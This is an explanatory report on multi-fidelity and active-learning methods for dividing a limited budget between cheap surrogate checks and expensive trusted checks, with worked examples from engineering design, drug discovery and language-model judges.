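# Multi-fidelity and active-learning methods for spending a limited budget of expensive checks

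## Many candidates, few trustworthy checks

Multi-fidelity and active-learning methods divide a limited budget between cheap but fallible tests and expensive but reliable ones. "Multi-fidelity" means combining tests of different accuracy, and "active learning" means using the results so far to choose each next test. Engineers use both to design aircraft, and chemists use them to search for drugs and materials. In recent years, AI researchers have applied closely related methods to the outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

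The two kinds of test can differ enormously in computing time. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026), one full flow simulation of a pointed body took 20.7 hours on 400 parallel processes, or about 8,300 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Simulating all 1,001 shapes in the study would have taken 8.3 million core-hours, more than two years on the same machines. A neural network that predicts the simulation's results evaluated all of them in 180 seconds. Simulating every shape is impractical in such a case, but it would be unwise to build a vehicle based on the network's predictions alone.

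### One budget, 1,000 designs

From here on, this report uses a smaller example, in which an AI generator proposes 1,000 designs for a part. Each design is a candidate. The trusted check is a full simulation of one design, which costs 100 units and whose result is treated as correct. A cheap check is any fast, fallible substitute for the trusted check. Here it is a surrogate, a statistical or neural model fitted to data to predict the trusted check's result, and each run costs 1 unit. The cost ratio c, the cost of a cheap check divided by the cost of a trusted one, is therefore 0.01. The total budget for both kinds of check is 6,000 units.

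Simulating every design would cost 100,000 units, so the budget covers 6 per cent of the job. It buys 60 full simulations and nothing else. Or it buys surrogate scores for all 1,000 designs, at 1,000 units, and 50 full simulations with the remaining 5,000. Scoring everything costs ten trusted checks, and whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how closely the surrogate's scores rise and fall with the simulation's results. The usual measure of this is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. A surrogate can have a high r and still be wrong about every design, if for instance it overstates them all by the same amount. (The example leaves out the cost of fitting the surrogate in the first place, which takes trusted results too. Assume that earlier projects paid for those.)

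Engineers usually call the trusted check the "high-fidelity model" and the quicker one the "low-fidelity model". *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes a high-fidelity model as one whose results the engineer or scientist trusts. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger) defines it as one with the accuracy the task requires, so the same model can be high-fidelity for one task and low-fidelity for another. For example, Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes simulation (RANS), which averages a turbulent flow over time, is the least accurate of three methods in the survey's ranking for studying turbulence, but the most accurate of three in the ranking that aerodynamic designers often use. Multi-fidelity methods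 do not correct errors in the high-fidelity model, so if the full simulation is wrong about the real part, the answer will be wrong however well the budget is spent.

The same roles appear in very different fields. *ShapeBench* (2026), a collection of test problems in aerodynamic design, includes a surrogate that starts from a vortex lattice calculation, a quick approximation of the pressure on a wing, and corrects it towards RANS results. *Efficient multidisciplinary design via Bayesian optimization* (2026) pairs two models of a whole drone, the better of which takes 262 times as much computing time as the other. In drug discovery, McDonald, Koscher and colleagues use three levels in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (2025): docking, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits its target protein; a laboratory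 test at a single dose; and a measurement over a range of doses, which they treat as the truth. They count each level against the budget by the time it takes rather than the materials it uses.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts human inspection of AI answers with quick signals such as self-consistency (whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly) and proxy rewards (scores meant to predict human approval). *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a human rater with an automated one and leaves the user to supply the cost ratio.

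| | Aircraft design | Drug discovery | Review of AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | wing or drone design | molecule | answer, or one step of reasoning |
| Trusted check | RANS simulation | test over a range of doses | human inspection |
| Cheap check | vortex lattice calculation | docking; single-dose test | self-consistency, proxy reward, automated rater |
| Cost ratio c | about 0.004 (the two drone models) | 0.01 for docking, 0.2 for the single-dose test | depends on the raters |
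| Budget | computing time | the price of 10 full tests per weekly round | computing, waiting time or money |

Docking happens to have the same cost ratio as the surrogate in the running example. The last column differs from the others because its trusted check is a person's judgement, and having experts judge AI outputs raises separate difficulties.

### Surrogates that report their own uncertainty

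A surrogate is much more useful when each of its scores comes with a measure of likely error. The standard tool for this is the Gaussian process, which gives every untested candidate a best guess and a standard deviation. It derives both from the assumption that similar candidates have similar results.

Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, explain the idea through the errors made by using a plain average as the guess for every design. If a tested design did far better than average, a slightly different design probably shares some of what made it good, so the guess for that design should move up as well. The adjustment is smaller for designs further away. In the simplest version, the correlation between two designs a distance d apart is exp(−d²), which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate.

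For example, suppose designs differ in only one dimension, scores have a known average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one tested design scored 120. At the tested design, the best guess is 120 and the standard deviation is zero. At distance 0.5, the correlation with the tested design is 0.78, so the best guess is 100 + 0.78 × 20, or about 116, with a standard deviation of 6.3. At distance 1, the guess falls to 107 and the standard deviation rises to 9.3. At distance 2, the test has almost no influence, so the guess and standard deviation are back to about 100 and 10, their values before the test.

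With many tested designs and many dimensions, the calculation uses all the correlations at once but behaves the same way. Fitting also estimates how quickly correlation falls with distance along each dimension. For example, if a small change in wall thickness alters the result a lot but a small change in colour has no effect, two designs that differ in thickness count as far apart, while two that differ only in colour count as close together.

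The standard deviation is zero at tested points only when the trusted check returns the same result every time, which is usual for simulations but not for laboratory tests. Elsewhere, the standard deviations are reliable only if the assumption about similarity is sound, so Jones and colleagues insist on validating the model before anyone uses it to steer a search. They leave out tested points and check whether the model predicts them. Gaussian processes also become slow as the data grow. McDonald and colleagues found refitting slow with their molecular data but accepted this because the experiments were slower still. Alternatives include groups of neural networks whose disagreement is used in place of the standard deviation.

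### Where the methods came from

Geologists faced this problem first, and in the early 1960s they began using kriging, which is essentially a Gaussian process, to estimate underground ore concentrations from a few drill cores. In 1964 Harold Kushner used the same kind of model to search for a function's best value. Active learning developed separately, in machine learning. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several models on the same examples, then requested the label of an input on which the models split evenly between yes and no. In the two toy problems they studied, error fell exponentially with the number of labels requested, but much more slowly when inputs were chosen at random. In 1998, when an automotive crash simulation could take twenty hours, Jones and colleagues turned Kushner's line of work into a practical algorithm for engineers. Their algorithm,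 efficient global optimization, chooses each new simulation by the improvement expected from it, but works with only one level of simulation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, used Gaussian processes to combine a few slow runs with many fast ones, with two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. The autoregressive model that descends from their work is still commonly used for this.

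### Three jobs for the same budget

"Checking the designs" can mean three things, and the fifty simulations in the running example should go to different designs in each case.

They may want the single best design, in which case most of the thousand don't matter and simulating a clearly mediocre one is a waste. Checks should go to designs that score well, plus some whose scores are so uncertain that they might turn out excellent. Jones and colleagues had this task in mind. Choosing the fifty at random would give only a 5 per cent chance of including the best design and about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the top ten.

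They may instead need a verdict on every design, because each one that passes will be used. An AI system that answers users' questions has the same need, since an excellent answer to one user doesn't help the next. In this case, 950 designs have to pass or fail on the surrogate's score alone, and the simulations should go to the designs whose scores are least decisive. Kiyani and colleagues allow three actions for each answer: accept it, reject it, or send it to the trusted check. They separately measure the share of bad answers accepted without the trusted check and the share of good answers rejected without it.

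The remaining task is to estimate the quality of the whole batch, for example the average score of what the generator produces, perhaps to decide whether to keep the generator at all. Fifty random simulations are useless for finding the best design, but they give the average with a standard error of about one seventh of the spread among designs, even without using the surrogate. Angelopoulos and colleagues improve on random choice by calling the expensive rater more often on items where the cheap one is likely to be wrong, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

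The distinction matters most when someone changes the question after the checks have been run. An average over the fifty most promising designs will overstate the generator's quality, however carefully the simulations are run. Even when the goal is to estimate a statistic, the best places to check depend on which statistic it is. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that a surrogate meant for estimating an average should be accurate everywhere, so checks can go wherever its uncertainty is greatest. If the target is the share of cases that fail, the surrogate needs to be accurate only near the boundary between pass and fail. A fast, approximate model may sort most cases into clearly safe and clearly failed, leaving a narrow band for the expensive checks.

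### Adaptation, fusion and filtering

After choosing which designs to simulate, researchers must still decide how to use the two sets of results. Peherstorfer and colleagues group methods for combining low-fidelity and high-fidelity models into three strategies.

Adaptation updates the low-fidelity check as trusted results come in. For example, if the first ten simulations average 8 points below the surrogate's scores, the simplest adaptation subtracts 8 from every surrogate score. Another multiplies each score by the ratio of simulation to surrogate results. Refitting a Gaussian process after each simulation is also adaptation, and the survey classifies efficient global optimization the same way.

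Fusion leaves the cheap check as it is and combines its outputs with the trusted ones in a single result. Suppose the surrogate's average over all 1,000 designs is 70. On fifty designs drawn at random, the simulation's average is 66 and the surrogate's is 72. The surrogate's figures suggest that the fifty were a slightly lucky draw, 2 points better than the batch as a whole, so the fused estimate lowers the simulation's average accordingly:

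estimate = 66 + (70 − 72) = 64.

The general formula multiplies the bracket by a weight that is larger when the two checks correlate strongly and zero when they don't correlate. Statisticians call this technique a control variate.

In filtering, the result of the cheap check determines whether the trusted one runs. The trusted check may run only on candidates that score above a threshold, or only where the cheap result looks unreliable. The traditional drug-discovery funnel that McDonald and colleagues describe is a filter of the first type, in which large libraries of molecules pass through successively more accurate and more expensive tests. The accept, reject or send rule for AI answers is closer to the second type.

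Real procedures mix these freely. For example, a laboratory can filter molecules by docking score and refit its surrogate every week on the ones that passed. The survey's methods all come from settings where both checks are computer models, and Peherstorfer and colleagues say only that many of them could potentially extend to other sources of information, such as experiments and expert opinion. Two of the three columns in the table above depend on that extension.

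### Keeping the trusted check in the loop

Peherstorfer and colleagues define a multi-fidelity method as one that uses fast models for speed and keeps the trusted model in the loop to guarantee the accuracy of the final result, even when the quality of the fast models is unknown. A poor fast model should therefore make the method less efficient but not make its result wrong. Replacing the full simulation with the surrogate would be faster still, but the result would only be as good as the surrogate, and usually nobody would know how good that was.

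The fused estimate shows why this can work. The bracket in the formula is the difference between two averages of the same surrogate's scores, one over all the designs and one over a random 50. The surrogate's errors affect both averages, so over repeated draws the difference averages out to zero and the estimate stays centred on the true value. In the worst case, the surrogate's scores are pure noise and the weight on the bracket should be zero. The buyer then has 50 useful simulations where the same money could have bought 60. If someone notices that the weight should be zero, the only penalty is a standard error about 10 per cent larger than 60 simulations would have given.

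The guarantee that the estimate is unbiased holds only if every region that can occur keeps some chance of a trusted check. Chaudhuri and Willcox state this condition for a method that uses a low-fidelity model to steer high-fidelity runs towards likely failures. A filter that never simulates low-scoring designs breaks the condition. If the surrogate gives low scores to an entire family of good designs, none of them will be simulated, and the error will go undetected.

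The principle is also weaker for two of the three jobs than for the third. In a search for the best design, the winner has been through a full simulation, so its score is right, but a bad surrogate can keep a better design from being simulated. When every design needs a verdict, 950 of them never get the trusted check. Errors among them go undetected unless some of the budget goes to random audits, which are trusted checks on candidates chosen at random regardless of score. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues includes such audits, sending a small random fraction of the confidently accepted and rejected answers for inspection. Later sections test where the principle holds, including cases where the generator has learned to produce designs that the surrogate scores highly.

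## Deciding whether the cheap check is worth using

A surrogate costs money to run even if it carries no information, so it is worth testing before committing the main budget. The decision depends mostly on the correlation r between cheap and trusted results and on the cost ratio c. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of search with a cheap source, describes that source by r² and c.

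### Measuring the correlation

Both numbers can come from a pilot sample, a small random set of candidates that all go through both checks. Recording what each run costs gives the cost ratio. The correlation, r, can be calculated from the scores, as in this example with five designs that score 60, 64, 70, 74 and 82 in the simulation and 70, 69, 78, 80 and 88 on the surrogate. The averages are 70 and 77. Subtracting the matching average from each score, multiplying the two differences for each design and adding the products gives 262. The squared differences add up to 296 for the simulation and 244 for the surrogate, so r is 262 divided by the square root of 296 × 244, or 0.97.

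This surrogate overstates all five designs, by 7 points on average, but that bias cancels in the fused estimate of an average. A surrogate that adds exactly 20 points to every design has an r of 1, and subtracting 20 recovers the simulation's result. But r is only 0.71 for a surrogate that is right on average and makes random errors that vary as much as the designs' true scores do. No correction can remove those errors, because nobody knows which designs the surrogate overrates.

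The correlation has to hold for the quantity the buyer wants to know. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that if this is the share of designs that fail, the two models need to classify the same case consistently. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with r = 0.9, and half of the designs pass each check, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is only 0.71. Bias matters here too, because a surrogate that adds 20 points will pass far too many designs until someone raises its pass mark.

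The correlation between the cheap and expensive checks also has to hold for the candidates being compared. Suppose a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Its correlation with the true scores is 0.89 among designs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.51 on a shortlist of similar designs with a standard deviation of 3. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found this pattern in language models that grade other models. The graders' scores correlated weakly with human judgements when the systems being compared were close in ability, even where the overall correlation on standard tests was high. A pilot on an easy mixture of good and bad candidates will therefore overstate how well the cheap check separates similar ones.

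### What a given correlation saves

For estimating an average, the saving follows from a short calculation. Suppose n designs get the trusted check and m designs, including those n, get the cheap one. With the best weight on the surrogate's correction, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(1 − r²)/n + r²/m,

in units of the variance among designs. The surrogate accounts for a share r² of the differences among designs, and the many cheap checks average that share out. Only trusted checks can average out the rest.

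Chaudhuri and Willcox give the result of choosing the numbers of checks as well as possible for a fixed budget, for any number of cheap models. With one cheap model, the variance relative to spending everything on trusted checks is

(√(1 − r²) + r√c)².

For r = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the first term is 0.436 and the second is 0.09. The square of their sum is 0.277, so reaching the same accuracy with trusted checks alone would cost about 3.6 times as much. The table gives this multiple for other values of r and c.

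| Correlation r | Cheap check free | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

For a given budget, using the cheap check increases the variance of the estimate if its correlation r with the trusted check is below 2√c/(1 + c), where c is its cost as a fraction of the trusted check's. This break-even correlation is 0.20 at c = 0.01, 0.57 at c = 0.1 and 0.94 at c = 0.5. For example, a surrogate with r = 0.9 that costs half as much as a simulation raises the variance by 15 per cent, because spending the same money on more simulations would have provided more information.

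Most of the savings come when r is close to 1. At c = 0.01, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the cost of reaching a given accuracy by about a quarter, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the cost by almost four fifths. The second increase saves so much because it reduces the share of variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained from 19 per cent to 2. A correlation of 0.7, which many people would call strong, saves less than half the money even when the cheap check costs almost nothing.

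By the same calculation, the best split of the budget is r/√(c(1 − r²)) cheap checks for every trusted one. For r = 0.9 and c = 0.01 that is about 21, so 6,000 units should cover 50 simulations and about 1,030 surrogate scores. The running example's 50 and 1,000 are therefore almost optimal for a surrogate of that quality, and together they give an estimate as precise as about 217 simulations would alone. With r = 0.99, it would be better to run 35 simulations and have the generator produce about 2,500 designs for the surrogate to score.

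### How far to trust a small pilot

The correlation r is itself an estimate. The usual approximation for its uncertainty assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed. If a pilot of 20 designs gives r = 0.9, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96. At c = 0.01, the saving could then be anything from 1.9-fold to about 7-fold. With 50 designs, the interval narrows to between 0.83 and 0.94, and the saving to between 2.4-fold and 5.3-fold. Estimates of lower correlations are less precise. If the pilot gives r = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 designs and from 0.07 to 0.77 with 20, so after the smaller pilot the surrogate could still be below break-even. For the five designs above, which gave r = 0.97, the interval starts at 0.66.

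Engineers on limited budgets can often run only 5 to 20 pilot points, according to Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*. They studied how errors in the pilot's statistics make the final plan worse, and attributed 74 per cent of the effect to errors in the estimated correlation between the two models and the rest to errors in the models' standard deviations.

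With one cheap check, though, a wrong estimate of the correlation r can do little harm to the saving and still make the result look more accurate than it is. Suppose the pilot gives 0.9 and the true value is 0.76. Splitting the budget for 0.9 still gives a 1.8-fold saving, compared with 1.9-fold for the best split, but the variance of the estimate is twice what was expected. Stanley and colleagues found that with small pilots, flexible methods that combine several cheap models could understate their own variance by a factor of ten, and that simpler methods did better. For the case of one cheap check, they replace the measured correlation with one chosen to limit the expected loss in the worst case that is plausible given the pilot. In a NASA simulation of a spacecraft's entry, descent and landing, this gave more accurate estimates when the pilot and the budget were small.

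The pilot also uses part of the budget. Running both checks on twenty designs takes 2,020 units, a third of the budget in the running example, and running them on fifty takes 5,050. *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025) describes three ways to account for this. Most of the literature leaves the pilot out of the budget, which inflates the reported savings. The alternatives are to count it and reuse its results, or to start with a small pilot and enlarge it in stages, reusing all the results. *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that adds pilot points until its error estimate indicates that the main run is a better use of the remaining budget. In theory and in tests that included a model of ice-sheet loss,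 the algorithm's accuracy came close to that of a plan made with the true correlations.

When the aim is to estimate an average, the pilot uses little extra budget because its results can be reused. The 20 random simulations count towards the 50 that the plan needs, and if the surrogate is useless, the buyer has lost 20 units. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) sets out a sensible routine: run the pilot, predict the error for every combination of models, keep the option of using only the trusted check, and include the pilot results in the final estimate. But Dixon and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased requires a pilot separate from the main sample.

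A random pilot is less useful when the goal is to find the best design, because most of its budget goes to designs nobody will build.

### Does the cheap check speed up a search?

The formula above applies to averages. For searches, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of search with and without a cheap source. Both searches used a Gaussian process and an acquisition function, a formula that scores possible next checks. They repeated every search from 20 starting points, with a budget worth 30 to 50 trusted checks. They measured the share of the cost that the cheap source saves in reaching 90 per cent of the trusted-only search's improvement. A negative number means that the cheap source added to the cost. They scored a search −1 if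 it never reached the 90 per cent level.

The study first tested two standard mathematical functions, Branin (two dimensions) and Park (four), using low-fidelity versions whose accuracy could be adjusted. It then tested three chemistry problems: finding the porous material that best separates xenon from krypton, and finding extreme values of two molecular properties, solvation energy and polarizability.

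| Problem | Cost ratio c | r² | Best saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good source | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Park, good source | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Branin, poor source | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park, poor source | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarizability, source made worse | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

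The 0.07 in the last row is the result for one acquisition function; the result for the other was −1. From these results, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a cheap source is worth using if c is below 0.1 and r² is above 0.8 (r above about 0.9). They offer this as guidance, not a guarantee, and the polarizability search succeeded with a somewhat higher c.

The savings also depend on how good a result the search must reach. On the test functions, using the cheap source produced a saving when the target was 90 per cent of the trusted-only search's improvement, but the saving turned negative when the target was to match that search completely. Someone who needs the best design rather than a very good one therefore has less reason to use the cheap source.

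A bigger difficulty is that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues measured r² on 100 points that had both results, which is at least twice as many trusted checks as the budget allowed for the whole search. A real user would not have that figure. They suggest estimating it from the search's initial sample or from earlier experiments, but the initial samples in their own runs contained about three trusted results at most, so in practice the rule needs past data on similar candidates.

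*Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (Judge, Mroz and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. The cheap check helped in two of the four problems, and it gave consistent gains only when its correlation with the trusted check was above 0.9 and it cost 10 to 100 times less. Single runs could be misleading. On one test function, a run with the cheap check found the optimum at a cost equivalent to 25.4 trusted checks, compared with 48.1 without it, but the trusted-only search did better over five runs. One of the failures used the same 608 porous materials on which Sabanza-Gil and colleagues saved 68 per cent. The correlation was just as high, but Judge and colleagues set the cost ratio at 0.2, while Sabanza-Gil and colleagues used 0.065, based on computing times of 15 and 230 minutes. The difference in cost ratio probably explains part of the gap, although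 the search settings also differed.

*A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports the same effect for a newer algorithm, which lost most of its advantage when the cheap check cost half as much as the trusted one. A very cheap check is not guaranteed to help either. *Review of multi-fidelity models* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2016) found no clear relationship between the cost ratio and the total saving in the 18 optimization papers, out of 120, that clearly reported both. The review suggests that one reason may be that very cheap models tend to be less accurate.

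### Guarding against an irrelevant source

When r isn't known in advance, standard search algorithms often fail to learn from their own results that a source is useless and stop using it, as Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*. They searched for the maximum of a six-dimensional test function with a cheap source that cost a fifth as much as a trusted check. When the source was a biased version of the target, it sped up the search. When the source was an unrelated function, the search never got as close to the maximum as a trusted-only search on the same budget. It kept querying the cheap source, and they suspect that it used too many rounds learning that the two functions were unrelated. In a variant where the irrelevant source cost 0.8 times as much as a trusted check, one algorithm spent 82 per cent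 of its budget on that source.

Their safeguard runs a cautious search alongside the ordinary one.

1. One Gaussian process learns from all results, cheap and trusted. A second learns from trusted results only, apart from the stand-ins described in step 4.
2. In each round, the second model proposes a design for the trusted check, as if no cheap source existed. The first model proposes any design at either level.
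3. The algorithm accepts the first model's proposal only if it meets two conditions. The first model must already be fairly certain about the design that the cautious search wanted to test, so that skipping the test loses little. And the proposed check must promise enough information about the maximum per unit of cost.
4. If both conditions hold, the algorithm runs the proposed check and gives the second model a stand-in for the test it missed, namely the first model's prediction. Otherwise it runs the cautious trusted check, and both models learn from the result.
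5. At the end, one more trusted check goes to the design with the best prediction among those about which the first model is fairly certain.

These rules keep the cautious search close to the path it would have taken using only the trusted check. Mikkola and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final result can fall short of the trusted-only result. The limit holds with high probability, and the user controls it through the first condition. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process describes the functions correctly, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so it is useful only early in a search. Over a full search, the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

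The safeguarded search mostly did well there. With the unrelated function as its source, its results stayed close to those of the trusted-only search. In another test the cheap source was the target with its sign reversed, so r was −1. Such a source would be perfect for estimating an average, where only the size of r matters. The standard searches handled it badly, probably because their model of how the sources relate allows only positive correlations, and the safeguard reduced the damage. The safeguard can also lose part of the benefit of a good source. One safeguarded algorithm ended up behind its ordinary counterpart when tuning a prediction program with a quick version of the training as the cheap check. Mikkola and colleagues expect the method to be most useful for human experts, who may know one region of the design space well and be wrong about the rest.

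### AI judges and the factor of two

Developers often have one language model, the judge, grade the answers of another, then use a small number of trusted labels to correct the grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed to estimate that model's accuracy. The limit holds no matter how many answers the judge grades.

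If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer is right 90 per cent of the time but provides no information, so r is zero. A judge with the same accuracy is most informative when it rejects all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and r² is 0.44. With free grades the saving is 1/(1 − r²), so each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that r² cannot exceed 0.5 for any judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the model's accuracy. They also show that no unbiased method can save more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²), so the saving with such a judge is at most a factor of two.

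High agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge. Suppose a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the judge rejects a random 5 per cent of its answers. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5 per cent of answers and gets the model's average score right, but its r is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of expensive checks needed. Uncorrected grades can also put models in the wrong order. If all the stronger models correctly answer every question that the judge does, grading them by the judge's answers exactly reverses their ranking. In a more realistic test, using Llama 3 70B as the judge put the ten best models badly out of order, although it scored 79 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

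The measured savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU and a set of expert comparisons between chatbot answers, they stayed below a factor of two except when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also had one judge, Llama 3.1 405B, report a probability for each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. This helped, but the savings stayed below a factor of two when the judge graded Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

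The theorem assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong, that the trusted labels go to a random sample of answers, and that the method ignores what a question's content might reveal about the judge's likely errors. For probability scores, the proof covers only the standard correction method. The most important assumption is that the judge is no better at grading than the model is at answering. It may be possible to use even fewer trusted labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized grader. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of trusted labels needed to as little as a quarter.

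The theorem also does not cover choosing which answers get a trusted label, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. Dorner and colleagues tried a simple version, which divides the questions into groups and corrects the judge's grades within each. For the strongest models, it rarely cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half compared with the same grouping without a judge. The theorem's limit applies only to estimating averages, so a judge that saves few labels may still help pick out answers for an expert to read. The limit applies equally to human raters, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are grading.

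## Combining cheap and expensive results in one predictor

A single correction for the whole batch is enough to estimate an average, but choosing or judging individual designs requires a prediction for each one, and the surrogate's error may differ from design to design. Suppose the surrogate scores thin-walled designs 10 points too high and thick-walled ones 10 points too low. If the batch contains equal numbers of both, the average error is zero, so a single correction changes nothing. A combined predictor uses the few designs with both surrogate and expensive results to learn how the error varies.

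### A scale factor and a correction

Most combined predictors descend from the model of Kennedy and O'Hagan, which assumes that

trusted result at x = ρ × cheap result at x + δ(x).

Here x is the design, ρ (rho) is a scale factor and δ(x) is a correction that varies smoothly with x. The model treats the cheap result and the correction as independent Gaussian processes. Statisticians call the model autoregressive because it predicts each fidelity level from the one below, and they call the calculation co-kriging. The scale factor is a slope, so halving all the cheap scores doubles ρ but leaves the correlation r unchanged. It can also be negative, so the model can use a cheap source whose scores tend to fall as the expensive ones rise.

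Forrester, Sóbester and Keane (2007), in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*, fit the parts in this order:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the cheap results alone, choosing the average, the spread and the rate at which correlation falls with distance so that the observed results are as probable as possible.
2. For each design with both results, subtract ρ times the cheap result from the trusted one. Choose ρ and the correction's own parameters together, so that these differences are as probable as possible.
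3. Predict the trusted result for any other design from all the data at once.

If a design has a trusted result but no cheap one, the Gaussian process from step 1 estimates the cheap result. When neither check is noisy, the predictions match the trusted results exactly.

Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, showed that working through the levels one at a time gives the same predictions as Kennedy and O'Hagan's joint calculation, provided that every design with a trusted result also has a cheap one. This version makes it easy to see how uncertainty passes upwards:

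variance of the prediction = ρ² × variance of the cheap estimate + variance of the correction.

Suppose ρ is 2, and at some untested design the standard deviation is 2 for the cheap estimate and 3 for the correction. The prediction's variance is 2² × 2² + 3² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. A cheap run on that design removes the first term and reduces the standard deviation to 3. More cheap runs can't reduce it further, because only trusted checks provide information about the correction. In the running example every design already has a surrogate score, so all the remaining uncertainty is in the correction.

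The formula treats ρ as known, although it is estimated from a few trusted results. Le Gratiet derives an extra term to account for the uncertainty in ρ. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* points out a larger omission in a common shortcut. The shortcut uses the best guess for the cheap result as if it were exact, so the stated variance covers only the uncertainty in the correction.

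Le Gratiet tested the model on a simulator of turbulent gas mixtures that takes 8 minutes on a fine mesh and 15 seconds on a coarse one. With five fine runs alone, the typical prediction error at 175 other points was 0.133. Adding 25 coarse runs, which together took less time than one more fine run, reduced the error to 0.038. The model's standard deviation was about 0.046, or 0.058 with the extra term, so it slightly overestimated the error.

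### The Forrester example

Forrester and colleagues illustrate the method with a function of one variable, x, between 0 and 1. The trusted function is (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4). The cheap one is half of that plus 10(x − 0.5) + 5, which simplifies to half the trusted function plus 10x. Rearranging gives

trusted = 2 × cheap − 20x,

so the true scale factor is 2 and the true correction is a straight line. They ran the cheap function at eleven evenly spaced points and the trusted one at only four.

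| x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted result | 3.03 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 15.83 |
| Cheap result | 1.51 | 4.06 | 5.93 | 17.91 |
| Trusted − 2 × cheap | 0 | −8 | −12 | −20 |

The four trusted results don't show that the function dips to −6.02 near x = 0.76, its lowest point. The cheap function is also misleading, because its lowest point is near x = 0.09. Combining the two gives the right answer. At x = 0.8 the cheap result is 5.525, so the prediction is 11.05 − 16 = −4.95, which equals the trusted value. A straight line between the trusted results at 0.6 and 1 would have given 7.8.

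Four trusted runs are enough because the low-fidelity runs already give the complicated shape. Only three numbers remain unknown: a scale factor and the slope and intercept of a straight line. Someone who knew that the correction was a straight line could find all three from three trusted runs and use the fourth as a test.

A Gaussian process doesn't know this, and Forrester and colleagues' fit gave a scale factor of 1.87. For any choice of ρ, the correction that remains to be learned is

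(1 − ρ/2) × trusted function − 10ρx.

With ρ = 0, the correction is the whole trusted function, and the cheap runs don't help. With ρ = 1.87, the correction contains only 6.5 per cent of the trusted function's ups and downs. Even joining the corrections at 0.6 and 1 with a straight line then gives −4.1 at x = 0.8, fairly close to the trusted value of −4.95. Park, Haftka and Kim (2018) showed in *Low-fidelity scale factor improves Bayesian multi-fidelity prediction* that the scale factor generally helps in this way. The fitting procedure picks the value that makes the correction less wavy and therefore easier to fit.

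The example also shows a limit of using the correlation r as a guide. Across the eleven points, r between the two functions is only about 0.79, so r² is 0.63, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.8. Yet the combined predictor is almost perfect, because the cheap function's errors follow a simple pattern in x. A plain correlation counts such errors as noise, so a pilot can lead us to underestimate a cheap check whose errors depend on the design in a regular way.

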